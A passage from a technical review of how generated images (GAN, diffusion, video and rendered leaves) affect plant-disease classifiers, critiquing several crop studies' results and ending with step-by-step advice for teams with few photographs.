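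They write in the abstract that the accuracy of all the networks fell with 10% of generated images and continued to fall with 25%. Their own results do not support this:

| Network | Photographs only | 10% generated images added | 25% generated images added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 96.42% | 98.15% | 98.57% |
| MobileViT | 97.57% | 97.92% | 98.61% |
| EfficientNetB3 | 98.81% | 98.92% | 98.88% |
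| ConvNeXt | 98.84% | 98.03% | 98.42% |
| CCT | 89.67% | 88.25% | 87.13% |
| Average of the five | 96.26% | 96.25% | 96.32% |

CCT and ConvNeXt did worse with both amounts, two other networks did better with both, and EfficientNetB3 barely changed. Only CCT matched the pattern described in the abstract, because ConvNeXt regained part of its loss at 25%. The average across the five networks changed by no more than a tenth of a point.

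Mandalapu and colleagues also report that ViT, a transformer-based network, confused similar diseases such as leaf mould and Septoria leaf spot more often after mixing. Some pairs may well have become harder to tell apart, but ViT's overall error rate fell from 3.6% to 1.4%. Their recall figures are identical to their accuracy figures, as happens when recall is averaged in proportion to class size, so they don't show whether ViT got worse at recognising any one disease.

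Much of the variation could be chance. The team reports no repeated runs, and the test set, a tenth of the collection, has between 1,100 and 2,310 images. ConvNeXt's drop at 10% is therefore a difference of 9–19 images, and EfficientNetB3's gain is one to three. ViT's gain is larger, at 24–50 images, but the mixtures also gave each network more training steps per pass through the data, so ViT might have improved with the same number of extra steps on photographs alone.

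The tomato test would probably not have revealed a benefit on new farms either. The team split one collection 70:20:10 and reports no grouping by farm, plant or session. Four of the five networks started above 96%, much like the cucumber classifiers on their original farms. LeafGAN added only 0.7 points to the cucumber classifiers on those farms, so a useful generator might also have produced roughly the flat average seen on tomato.

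The generator may have been poor. The team saw repeated lesions and discolorations in the generated tomato leaves and interpreted them as mode collapse, though they did not measure variety. They trained for 40 passes through the data, compared with 200 for Cap and colleagues, and used a learning rate of 0.001 instead of the standard CycleGAN rate of 0.0002. Tomato leaves are made up of several leaflets, which could confuse a mask designed for single cucumber leaves. Given these differences, the study can't show that LeafGAN is unsuitable for tomato.

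### Grape leaves from a GAN and from computer graphics

The grape study by Leite and colleagues has a more typical shortage of diseased leaves, with 800 healthy leaves and 50 for each disease. It also compares GAN images with rendered ones. To make the rendered leaves, the team photographed grape leaves on a white background, wrapped the pictures around three-dimensional models, and then drew lesions with adjustable patterns. A black-rot lesion, for instance, has four rings of colour, from yellow at the edge through two shades of brown to grey in the middle. The program varies the lesions, leaf angle, light and camera for each picture, which takes about ten seconds to produce.

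The team rendered 13,202 images to resemble laboratory photographs and 5,180 to resemble field photographs. They trained three networks on subsets of the real photographs, either alone or combined with generated or rendered images. They repeated the training five times at each subset size, using different training and validation splits. Their main score was F1 averaged over the four classes.

On the 3,689 laboratory test images, rendered leaves helped most when the subset was below 20% of the full set, or fewer than ten photographs per disease. From 20% up, mixtures with GAN images did better than those with rendered leaves, although the differences shrank above 50%. Both kinds of mixture did better than photographs alone.

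The field test used 555 images, and scores were lower throughout. Rendered leaves helped MobileNetV2 at every subset size and gave it the best result in the study, an F1 of about 0.57. On average, rendered leaves did slightly better than GAN images with InceptionV3 and slightly worse with ResNet50V2. Scores from training on photographs alone kept improving above the 50% subset, while scores from the mixtures often levelled off. Results varied more between the five runs with GAN images than with rendered leaves.

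These results fit the distinction between the two gaps. Each CycleGAN trained only on laboratory photographs from its subset, so it could at best supply more laboratory leaves. For the field-like rendered images, the team deliberately added varied light and cluttered backgrounds. Networks trained only on rendered leaves reached an F1 between 0.35 and 0.5 in the field. They scored about 0.4 on the laboratory images, so the rendered leaves were the only training set without a clear fall in F1 from laboratory to field.

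The comparison between rendered and GAN images was not quite even, though. The team added only enough GAN images to bring each disease up to the size of the healthy class. With rendered leaves, they also tried larger amounts and looked for the best ratio at each subset size, with random erasing (blanking out part of an image) as extra augmentation. They do not say whether they chose the ratio on validation or test images. The 0.57 is also the highest result from many combinations of network, training set and subset size. It came from the 50% subset, with 25 photographs of each disease, and could be partly luck.

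The rendered sets also included healthy leaves, whereas only the diseased classes received GAN images. For example, adding all 5,180 field-like images to the full training set would lower the correlation between image source and label from 0.89 to 0.47. The rendered mixtures may have done better in the field partly because image source was a weaker shortcut to the label, not only because of their light and backgrounds.

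The laboratory test gives some evidence that classifiers trained with GAN images did not recognize disease by generator traces alone. The diseased leaves in the test are real photographs without these traces, so a classifier that relied only on traces would have missed every diseased leaf. Classifiers trained on mixtures with GAN images did better than those trained on photographs alone. They may still have relied partly on the traces. Recall for each class would help settle this, but Leite and colleagues report only averages over the classes.

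The healthy images also affect the scores, because they came from a version of PlantVillage that already contained altered copies. PlantVillage has 4,062 grape photographs. The three diseases account for 3,639 of the images in the training and laboratory test sets, which leaves only 423 photographs of healthy leaves. The study used 1,000 healthy images, so more than half are probably altered copies, and versions of one photograph may be in both sets. The CycleGANs would then have had fewer than 800 different leaves and backgrounds to translate.

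In the field test, the healthy and esca photographs came from one public collection, while the black rot and leaf blight photographs came from another, with a few more black rot images from PlantDoc. Low recall for black rot could therefore reflect a particular camera or vineyard instead of the disease. The test also had only 39 black rot images, so a recall of 50% would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. The team also removed leaf blight pictures with hands in them, although growers would take such pictures with their phones.

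Leite and colleagues tried LeafGAN on 4,639 grape photographs and found that it placed lesions irregularly, while CycleGAN kept the leaves intact. They attribute this to a lack of detailed annotations, but LeafGAN's mask needs no hand-drawn outlines, so the smaller number of photographs is a more likely cause. The training and laboratory test sets also add up to 4,639 photographs, so the team may have chosen CycleGAN partly by looking at results from test photographs, although the CycleGANs in the experiment itself trained on their own subsets.

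### Mixing ratios on watermelon

Some recent studies use diffusion models instead of GANs, which helps separate the effect of mixing from the faults of GANs. In *Improving watermelon (Citrullus lanatus) disease classification with generative artificial intelligence*, Rai, Boyd and colleagues (2025) followed advice from *PhytoSynth*, an earlier paper by the same group, and trained Stable Diffusion on one disease at a time. They used 30 to 35 photographs for each of anthracnose, downy mildew, mosaic virus and healthy leaves. Their classifier sorted leaves into fungal (anthracnose or downy mildew), virus and healthy classes.

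| Training images per class | F1, fungal | F1, healthy | F1, virus | Weighted F1 in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 526 photographs | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 510 generated | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| 1,021, half generated | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 5,614, ten generated for each photograph | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The weighted F1 scores in the first two rows cannot be right, because they are higher than the best F1 for any single class, which is 0.59 in both rows. The classes are almost equal in size, so the correct weighted F1 is about 0.43 for photographs alone and 0.44 for generated images alone.

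This correction makes the gain from mixing look even larger, but it also makes the baseline more suspicious. With more than 500 photographs of each class from the same experimental site, a large pretrained network recognised only 25% of fungal leaves and 21% of virus leaves, and labelled nearly everything healthy. The training run may have failed. The largest mixture also had almost eleven times as many images as the photograph-only set, so the network received far more updates in each pass. Rai and colleagues did not train on the same number of rotated or recoloured copies, which would have shown whether the generated images mattered.

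A later version of the study by Rai and co-authors supports this caution. The weighted F1 is now 0.72 for photographs alone, 0.81 with equal numbers of photographs and generated images, and 0.98 with ten generated images per photograph. Equal mixing still raises the score, but by 9 points, compared with 27 in the first version's stated scores.

This design improves on the grape study's in one respect, by giving every class the same number of generated images. Knowing that an image was generated therefore gave no clue to its label, so the near-perfect scores can't come from labeling every generated image as diseased.

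However, these results don't show that the classifier works on other farms. All the test photographs came from one site, as the team acknowledges, and the team does not report keeping all photographs of a plant, or all those from a day, on the same side of the training-test split. In the first version, the classifier trained with the largest mixture made one error on 340 test photographs, an accuracy that no classifier in the cucumber or grape studies approached on new farms. The generated leaves were also mostly dark green, whereas the photographed ones were light green in the sun. The classifier performed well despite that difference when its training set included real photographs, but when trained only on generated images, it labelled 64 healthy and 92 virus leaves as fungal.

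### Strawberry leaves from video

Miski trained classifiers only on generated images and reached 98.71% on real strawberry leaves, the best score in these studies for a classifier trained without photographs of the crop. The images were frames from 16 five-second videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Miski made each video from one PlantVillage photograph and a text prompt specifying a plain grey background and changing light. After removing near-duplicate and blurred frames, Miski had 739 images of healthy leaves and 728 of damaged ones.

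Six small networks, pretrained on ImageNet, learned only a new final layer from these frames. On 618 real images, half of them healthy, their accuracy ranged from 92.88% to 98.71%. The best network, ResNet-18, made eight errors. The generated frames had poor FIDs, 129 and 121, but were good enough for this task. As with the hologram stickers, FID predicted classifier accuracy poorly.

The classifier only had to tell healthy leaves from damaged ones, whatever the cause, which is easier than diagnosis. The test was also easy because the real images, from PlantVillage and a second public collection, were taken under what Miski describes as controlled conditions. Both the prompts and the reference photographs led Sora towards similar pictures. Miski kept the 16 reference photographs out of the test, but other photographs from the same sessions could remain in it. The result is evidence that a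 general video generator can imitate laboratory photographs, and Miski calls for further tests in open fields.

It is also unclear how much labelling the generated frames saved. Miski used 388 labelled photographs as a validation set to decide when to stop training, but the study doesn't include the natural comparison, a classifier trained on those photographs. For the later five-fold cross-validation, Miski pooled the generated frames with the validation photographs, so the result of 98.90% isn't purely synthetic-to-real either.

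### A comparison of several generators

Mehta's George Washington University thesis, *Synthetic and Augmented Data Methods for Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Detection Models* (2025), compares GANs, diffusion models and online image tools, with tests on laboratory and real-world images. GAN images were the most realistic and varied, while images from diffusion models and online tools were limited in both respects. This contradicts the usual expectation that diffusion models add variety, but the ranking may depend on how much each model had learned about the crop.

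In Mehta's study, neither altered copies nor generated images alone produced classifiers that worked well enough on real-world images. Blended training sets did better. The abstract gives no accuracies, so the study is evidence of the effect's direction but not its size. The watermelon study also found that generated images work better alongside photographs than in place of them. Miski's classifiers did well without photographs in training, but the test used laboratory images and only two classes.

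### The studies side by side

Only the cucumber and grape studies and Mehta's thesis tested classifiers on images from outside the training collection and its conditions.

| Study | Crop | Generator | Test images | Effect of generated images | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazki and colleagues | Tomato | AR-GAN | Same collection | Accuracy up 5.2%, against 0.8% with altered copies | No new farms |
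| Abbas and colleagues | Tomato | Conditional GAN | PlantVillage | 97.11% with ten classes | Laboratory photographs only |
| Cap and colleagues | Cucumber | LeafGAN and CycleGAN | 4,389 photographs from other farms | Up 7.4 points with LeafGAN, 0.7 with CycleGAN | No control with real backgrounds alone |
| Mandalapu and colleagues | Tomato | LeafGAN | A tenth of the same collection | Two networks up, two down, one almost level | No repeated runs or new farms |
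| Leite and colleagues | Grape | CycleGAN, compared with rendered leaves | 3,689 laboratory and 555 field images | GAN usually ahead in the laboratory test; rendered leaves often level or ahead in the field | GAN images only in diseased classes; no recall by class |
| Rai and colleagues | Watermelon | Stable Diffusion | About 340 photographs from the same site | Weighted F1 up from 0.72 to 0.98 in the later version | Larger mixtures also meant more training |
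| Miski | Strawberry | Sora | 618 images taken under controlled conditions | 98.71% from generated frames alone | No field test and no classifier trained on photographs |
| Mehta | Plant diseases in general | GANs, diffusion models and online tools | Laboratory and real-world images | Blended sets better than generated images alone | No accuracies in the abstract |

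## How to mix generated and real images with less risk

No single remedy covers distribution shift, class leakage and generator shortcuts. Most address only one of them, so a team usually has to combine several remedies.

### Equal shares in every class

Adding generated images to every class, including healthy leaves, makes the generator's trace less useful as a shortcut. The correlation between source and label disappears only when generated images make up the same share of each class, which is stricter than adding the same number to each. In the blight example, with 900 healthy photographs and 100 blighted ones:

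| Generated images added | Generated share of healthy class | Generated share of blighted class | Source–label correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 blighted | 0% | 89% | 0.89 |
| 800 healthy, 800 blighted | 47% | 89% | 0.41 |
| 7,200 healthy, 800 blighted | 89% | 89% | 0 |

The last mixture brings back the nine-to-one imbalance between the classes. An easier method is to build every training batch from 16 healthy photographs, 16 blighted photographs, 16 generated healthy leaves and 16 generated blighted leaves. Half of each class is then generated, so a rule based only on whether an image is real or generated is right half the time. Training still uses every photograph, but each blighted one appears nine times as often as each healthy one.

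Giving each class the same share of generated images doesn't correct faults in those images. If half the diseased images were generated, the earlier classifier, which missed 40% of real diseased leaves and 2% of generated ones, would have a measured error of 21%, still 19 points below its error on real leaves. And if 15% of the generated blighted leaves show another disease, adding generated healthy leaves does not correct them.

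Traces can also differ between classes, as they did in Wimmer and colleagues' sticker images. Healthy leaves from CycleGAN's second generator may carry a different trace from the diseased ones.

Moon, Nam and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence in *SYNAuG* for spreading generated images evenly across classes. They started with 100 classes of everyday pictures, 500 per class, and replaced photographs with images from Stable Diffusion. Accuracy was 43.96% when they replaced every photograph in half the classes, and 41.11% when they replaced 99% of the photographs in every class. Keeping five photographs in every class therefore gave almost the same accuracy as keeping all 500 in each of half the classes. A source shortcut would explain this, but they did not test for one, and distribution shift also has a greater effect on a class with no photographs.

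Moon and colleagues also tried mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, so that some training images are part photograph and part generated. On an unbalanced version of the collection filled up with generated images, mixup raised accuracy from 53.54% to 55.45%. Fine-tuning the last layer on equal numbers of photographs per class raised it to 58.59%. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* suggests that mixup may keep a network from memorising clues to an image's source, but does not test this directly.

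### Two-stage training

Qraitem and colleagues prove that some bias survives in any such mixture, and they avoid mixing altogether. They first train a network only on generated images, with equal numbers for every combination of class and background, then fine-tune it only on photographs. All the images in a stage have the same source, so the source can't help predict the label.

They compared this method with two ways of mixing on three datasets: faces classified as smiling or not, with a gender bias; faces classified by gender, with an age bias; and the dogs and birds described earlier, with a background bias. They varied the share of each class that belonged to its most common group, using five levels from 90% to 99.9% for the faces and levels starting at 95% for the animals. Two-stage training matched or beat both mixtures throughout, improving accuracy on the worst group by up to 20%.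 On the faces, the mixtures did much worse as the bias grew, while two-stage training did about equally well at every level.

Training on generated images first and photographs second works better than the reverse. On the animals, worst-group accuracy was 72.6% in that order, 59.6% in the reverse order, and 51.2% with generated images alone. Balancing the generated images also helps. On the smiling faces, worst-group accuracy was 58.9% without generated images, 69.6% after pretraining on generated images with the same bias as the photographs, and 82.3% after pretraining on balanced ones.

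Balance is harder to achieve with crops. Stable Diffusion had trained on many images of dogs and sofas, but a GAN trained on 50 leaves from one greenhouse has seen no vineyard backgrounds. The GAN could instead turn photographs of healthy vineyard leaves into diseased ones and keep the backgrounds, as LeafGAN does. Class leakage would still do harm in the first stage. The real photographs in the second stage might correct some of that harm, but Qraitem and colleagues did not test this.

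Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, object that fine-tuning the whole network on biased photographs can bring the bias back unless researchers tune the settings extensively. They fine-tune only the last layer and draw each class equally often. They also compare both approaches with GroupDRO, which uses no generated images and gives more weight to the group with the highest loss. These are averages of their worst-group results on one set of birds and two sets of faces:

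| Method | Original bias | 99.9% bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on photographs | 61.9% | 30.6% |
| GroupDRO on photographs | 87.3% | 27.1% |
| Qraitem and colleagues' two stages | 68.6% | 45.0% |
| Last layer only, standard Stable Diffusion | 71.0% | 71.6% |
| Last layer only, Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on clusters of similar photographs | 82.7% | 75.5% |

The objection has some support. On one face dataset with 99.9% bias, fine-tuning the whole network gave 22.8%, below the 31.7% from ordinary training. But Basu and colleagues also filtered their images and added a term to the training loss, so the last layer may not explain the whole difference. On the other face dataset, at its original bias, their method with standard Stable Diffusion scored 62.0%, against 67.4% for Qraitem and colleagues' method and 74.3% for ordinary training. A crop team can compare both versions of the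 second stage on its validation farms and choose the better one.

GroupDRO, a reweighting method, performed best at the original level of bias but was nearly the worst when the rare groups had almost no photographs. For crops, this suggests that reweighting the existing photographs may work better than generating more if a disease appears against several backgrounds, even in a modest number of photographs. Generated images are more useful when nearly all the photographs of diseased leaves come from the same greenhouse.

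### Filtering by software

Filtering mainly aims to reduce class leakage. Many filters use CLIP, a network trained on captioned images. *Advancing Fine-Grained Classification by Structure and Subject Preserving Augmentation* (2024) first discards images that CLIP does not recognise as the right kind of object, such as a car. It then discards images whose intended class is not in a baseline classifier's top ten predictions. With only four grape classes, this second test would reject nothing, because every class would be in the top ten.

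The evidence for CLIP filters is mixed. *Not Just Pretty Pictures* (2022) reports no consistent improvement from discarding the worst 10%, 25% or 50% of generated images. Basu and colleagues kept the best 75% and call filtering essential. Geng and colleagues kept only the top 30%, and their generated images still never did better than real ones. CLIP may also be poor at distinguishing black rot from esca because its training was general.

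A classifier trained on the team's own photographs knows the right classes, but it has learned them from the same few leaves as the generator. Suppose a generator makes 800 images of disease A, of which 120 show disease B, and a classifier keeps those that it labels A. The pass rates are invented:

| What the image shows | Before filtering | Share kept | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical lesions of A | 480 | 95% | 456 |
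| Early lesions of A | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| Lesions of B | 120 | 40% | 48 |
| Total | 800 | | 564 |

The leakage rate falls from 15% to 8.5%, but the share of early lesions falls from 25% to 11%. The filter has removed most of the images that could have improved a new classifier. The 48 remaining images of B are the ones the filter misclassifies as A, so a classifier trained on them will tend to make the same error. Training the filter on photographs that the generator never used would make the two models' errors less alike, but a team with 50 photographs would then have only 25 for each.

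*High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection* (2025) chooses generated images together, as a set whose feature covariance matches that of the photographs, which favours variety. The method beat the alternatives in one comparison and matched the best of them in another, where four in five candidate images came from collapsed generators. However, the covariance is hard to estimate from 50 photographs. *Let Training Guide Selection* (2026) reduces the features to 32 dimensions before applying the method. A set matched to the photographs will also lack any disease stages missing from them.

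### Filtering by an expert

A plant pathologist has knowledge that the 50 photographs don't contain, and can check symptoms even in convincing generated images. In *GAN-based Synthetic Medical Image Augmentation for increased CNN Performance* (2018), two radiologists sorted real and generated liver lesions into three types. One was right on 78% of the real lesions and 77.5% of the generated ones, and the other on 69.2% of each. When asked to tell generated lesions from real ones, they were right only 62.5% and 58.6% of the time. An expert's approval is therefore evidence about the disease in an image, but little evidence about whether the generator left traces in it.

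Two experts check images more reliably than one. For the field photographs in *AgroVisNet* (2026), agronomists checked the disease, the plant part and the severity in each image, and the team dropped any image the agronomists disagreed on. The same rule would suit generated training images, though it would also remove some early and unusual cases. It is riskier for a test set, because removing the hard cases makes a classifier look better than it is.

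### How many generated images to add

Researchers usually add enough generated images to make the classes equal in size. Ma and Zhang (2026) show in *Synthetic Augmentation in Imbalanced Learning* that the best number can be higher or lower than this, and is sometimes zero.

Let R(θ) be the loss of a classifier with parameters θ, averaged so that healthy and diseased leaves count equally. If a share $\pi_0$ of the training images are healthy photographs and a share $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ are generated diseased leaves, training minimises

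$$R_{\text{mix}}(\theta)=R(\theta)+\left(\pi_0-\tfrac12\right)A(\theta)+\pi_{\text{gen}}\,M(\theta)$$

A is the average loss on healthy photographs minus the average loss on diseased ones. M, the generator mismatch, is the average loss on generated diseased leaves minus the average loss on photographed ones. Balancing the classes sets $\pi_0$ to one half and removes the middle term, but it increases the weight on M.

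The outcome depends on the slopes of A and M at the best value of θ, because those slopes pull training away from that value. If A has no slope there, imbalance isn't the main problem, and an imperfect generator can only make things worse. Ma and Zhang simulated this case with 2,000 examples of one class and 100 of the other, and only a perfect generator helped. If A and M slope along the same line, the right number of images can make the two pulls cancel, but if M also slopes in another direction, no number of images can cancel them completely.

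One of Ma and Zhang's examples becomes concrete if x measures how brown a leaf is. Say that x averages 0 on healthy leaves and 1 on diseased ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The generator makes its lesions too faint, so x averages only 0.5 on its leaves. The classifier predicts θx, the target is 0 for healthy and 1 for diseased, and training minimises the squared error. With $n_0$ healthy photographs, $n_1$ diseased ones and m generated ones, the result is

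$$\theta=\frac{n_1+0.5\,m}{n_0+2n_1+1.25\,m}$$

The best value, with both real classes counted equally, is 1/3. For 800 healthy and 50 diseased photographs:

| Generated images | θ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.056 |
| 750 (equal classes) | 0.231 |
| 3,000 | 0.333 |
| 6,000 | 0.363 |

The best number of generated images is 3,000, four times the number that balances the classes. This number depends on the generator's fault. If the lesions were too dark instead, with an average of 1.5, the best number would be 600.

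Changing the number of generated images will not stop a classifier from relying on a generator trace, unless those images are a negligible part of the training set. Suppose the generated lesions are as brown as real ones, but a second measurement averages 0 in all photographs and 1 in the generated images. With 750 generated images, the fitted classifier gives browning a weight of 0.26 and the trace a weight of 0.24. A different number of images would alter these weights, but the remedy is to change how the images enter training, with equal shares or two stages.

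No team knows these slopes in advance. Ma and Zhang recommend trying several numbers of generated samples around the number that balances the classes, then choosing the one with the lowest loss on held-back real data, with both classes weighted equally. They tested this on hospital records, where the chosen number came close to the best one. For predicting deaths with one type of classifier, the best number was often only 40% to 60% of the balancing number. The records were tables of measurements and the generators were simple, so these percentages don't apply to leaf images.

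The generator has to train from scratch each time on the data not held back. That takes a lot of computation with a GAN, and the results are noisy with 50 photographs because a held-back fifth contains only ten diseased leaves. In their theory, Ma and Zhang also assume that the generated images are independent of the photographs used to train the classifier, which is false when a GAN learns from those same photographs. Splitting the photographs between the generator and the classifier restores independence but halves the number each can train on.

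### Gains that a new threshold can provide

A classifier usually gives each leaf a score and labels it diseased if the score is above 0.5. When diseased leaves are rare in training, their scores can all be low. The classifier may then score diseased leaves above healthy ones and still label nearly every leaf healthy. Lowering the threshold fixes this without new images.

Ma, Lyu and Zhang (2026) ask in *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* when generated data can improve the ranking itself. If the model can represent the correct ranking, training on real data already aims at it. Generated data may then reduce random error in a small sample, but can't provide a better target. If the model can't represent the ranking well under severe imbalance, changing the class balance can lead to a better ranking.

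Their simulations had 10,000 training examples, 5% of them in the rare class. With logistic regression, a simple linear model, adding artificial examples greatly improved results at the 0.5 threshold, but tuning the original model's threshold helped about as much. With a small neural network, artificial examples also improved the ranking, and tuning the threshold alone could not match the full gain. The gain was largest with a moderate number of artificial examples and shrank as more imperfect ones were added. Repeating the real examples also helped the network, so a crop team should compare its GAN with repeated photographs and a tuned threshold.

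A similar peak appears with images. *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks* (2026) reports that F1 for a rare class in a medical dataset rose from 0.193 with real images only to 0.686 at a 4× ratio of generated images. Larger additions brought smaller gains or slight losses. The low starting score may be partly due to a badly placed threshold.

### Reweighting, ordinary augmentation and more photographs

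Counting each of 50 black-rot photographs 16 times balances them against 800 healthy ones without adding generator traces or images of the wrong disease. In Qraitem and colleagues' experiments, showing rare groups more often gave a worst-group accuracy of about 60%, judging by the gains they report. Adding a balanced generated set without any correction gave 52.6%, and two-stage training gave 70.3%. However, a network can memorise the 50 photographs when they are repeated.

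Rotating, cropping and brightening the copied photographs makes them harder for the model to memorise and usually keeps the label right, although strong colour changes can hide a yellow or brown symptom. Nazki and colleagues found that altered copies helped less than GAN images, but they tested on photographs similar to those used in training. Neither method adds lesions or farms that are missing from the original photographs.

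A team can also add real photographs from other sources instead of generated images. Geng and colleagues searched Stable Diffusion's training images by caption or by similarity to the class name, and removed copies of their test images. On all five tasks, the photographs they found worked at least as well as the same number of generated images. Generated images sometimes lowered accuracy, including on cars and flowers. For crops, *SAGE* (2026) combines about 839,000 images from many sources, covering 1,251 disease classes. Experts had to merge different names for the same disease, and some of the raw images were mislabelled or showed healthy tissue, so a pathologist should check any borrowed images.

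New field photographs, especially from new farms, are the most reliable way to narrow the collection gap. Visiting five growers in a day could help more than working on a GAN for a week. The formula for the effective number of test photographs shows roughly how much new farms add. With a within-farm correlation of 0.2, 50 photographs from one farm count as about 4.6 independent ones, while 25 photographs spread over five farms count as about 14.

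### Steps for a team with 50 photographs

1. Look for more photographs of the disease in existing collections and on other farms. Have two experts confirm the diagnosis, and leave images on which they disagree out of the training set.
2. Divide the photographs by farm before training anything. If the disease occurs on only a few farms, hold out each in turn and repeat every later step without it.
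3. Train a classifier on photographs only, with repeated and altered copies of the rare disease, and tune its threshold on the validation farms. Stop here if recall and the number of false alarms are good enough.
4. Otherwise, train a generator on the training farms only. Translating healthy field photographs while keeping their backgrounds is the best-supported choice, although LeafGAN had at least 2,000 diseased leaves to learn from.
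5. Generate images for every class, including healthy leaves. Ask an expert to check a sample mixed with confirmed photographs, and go back to step 4 if the wrong disease appears often.
6. Pretrain on equal numbers of generated images per class, then fine-tune on photographs in balanced batches. Try fine-tuning both the whole network and the last layer alone.
7. Compare several amounts, such as half, one and two times the number that balances the classes, and choose on the validation farms. Include zero.
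8. Run the held-out field test once, comparing the chosen classifier with the one from step 3. Keep the generated images only if recall for the rare disease improves by more than the margin of error and the other classes don't lose too much.
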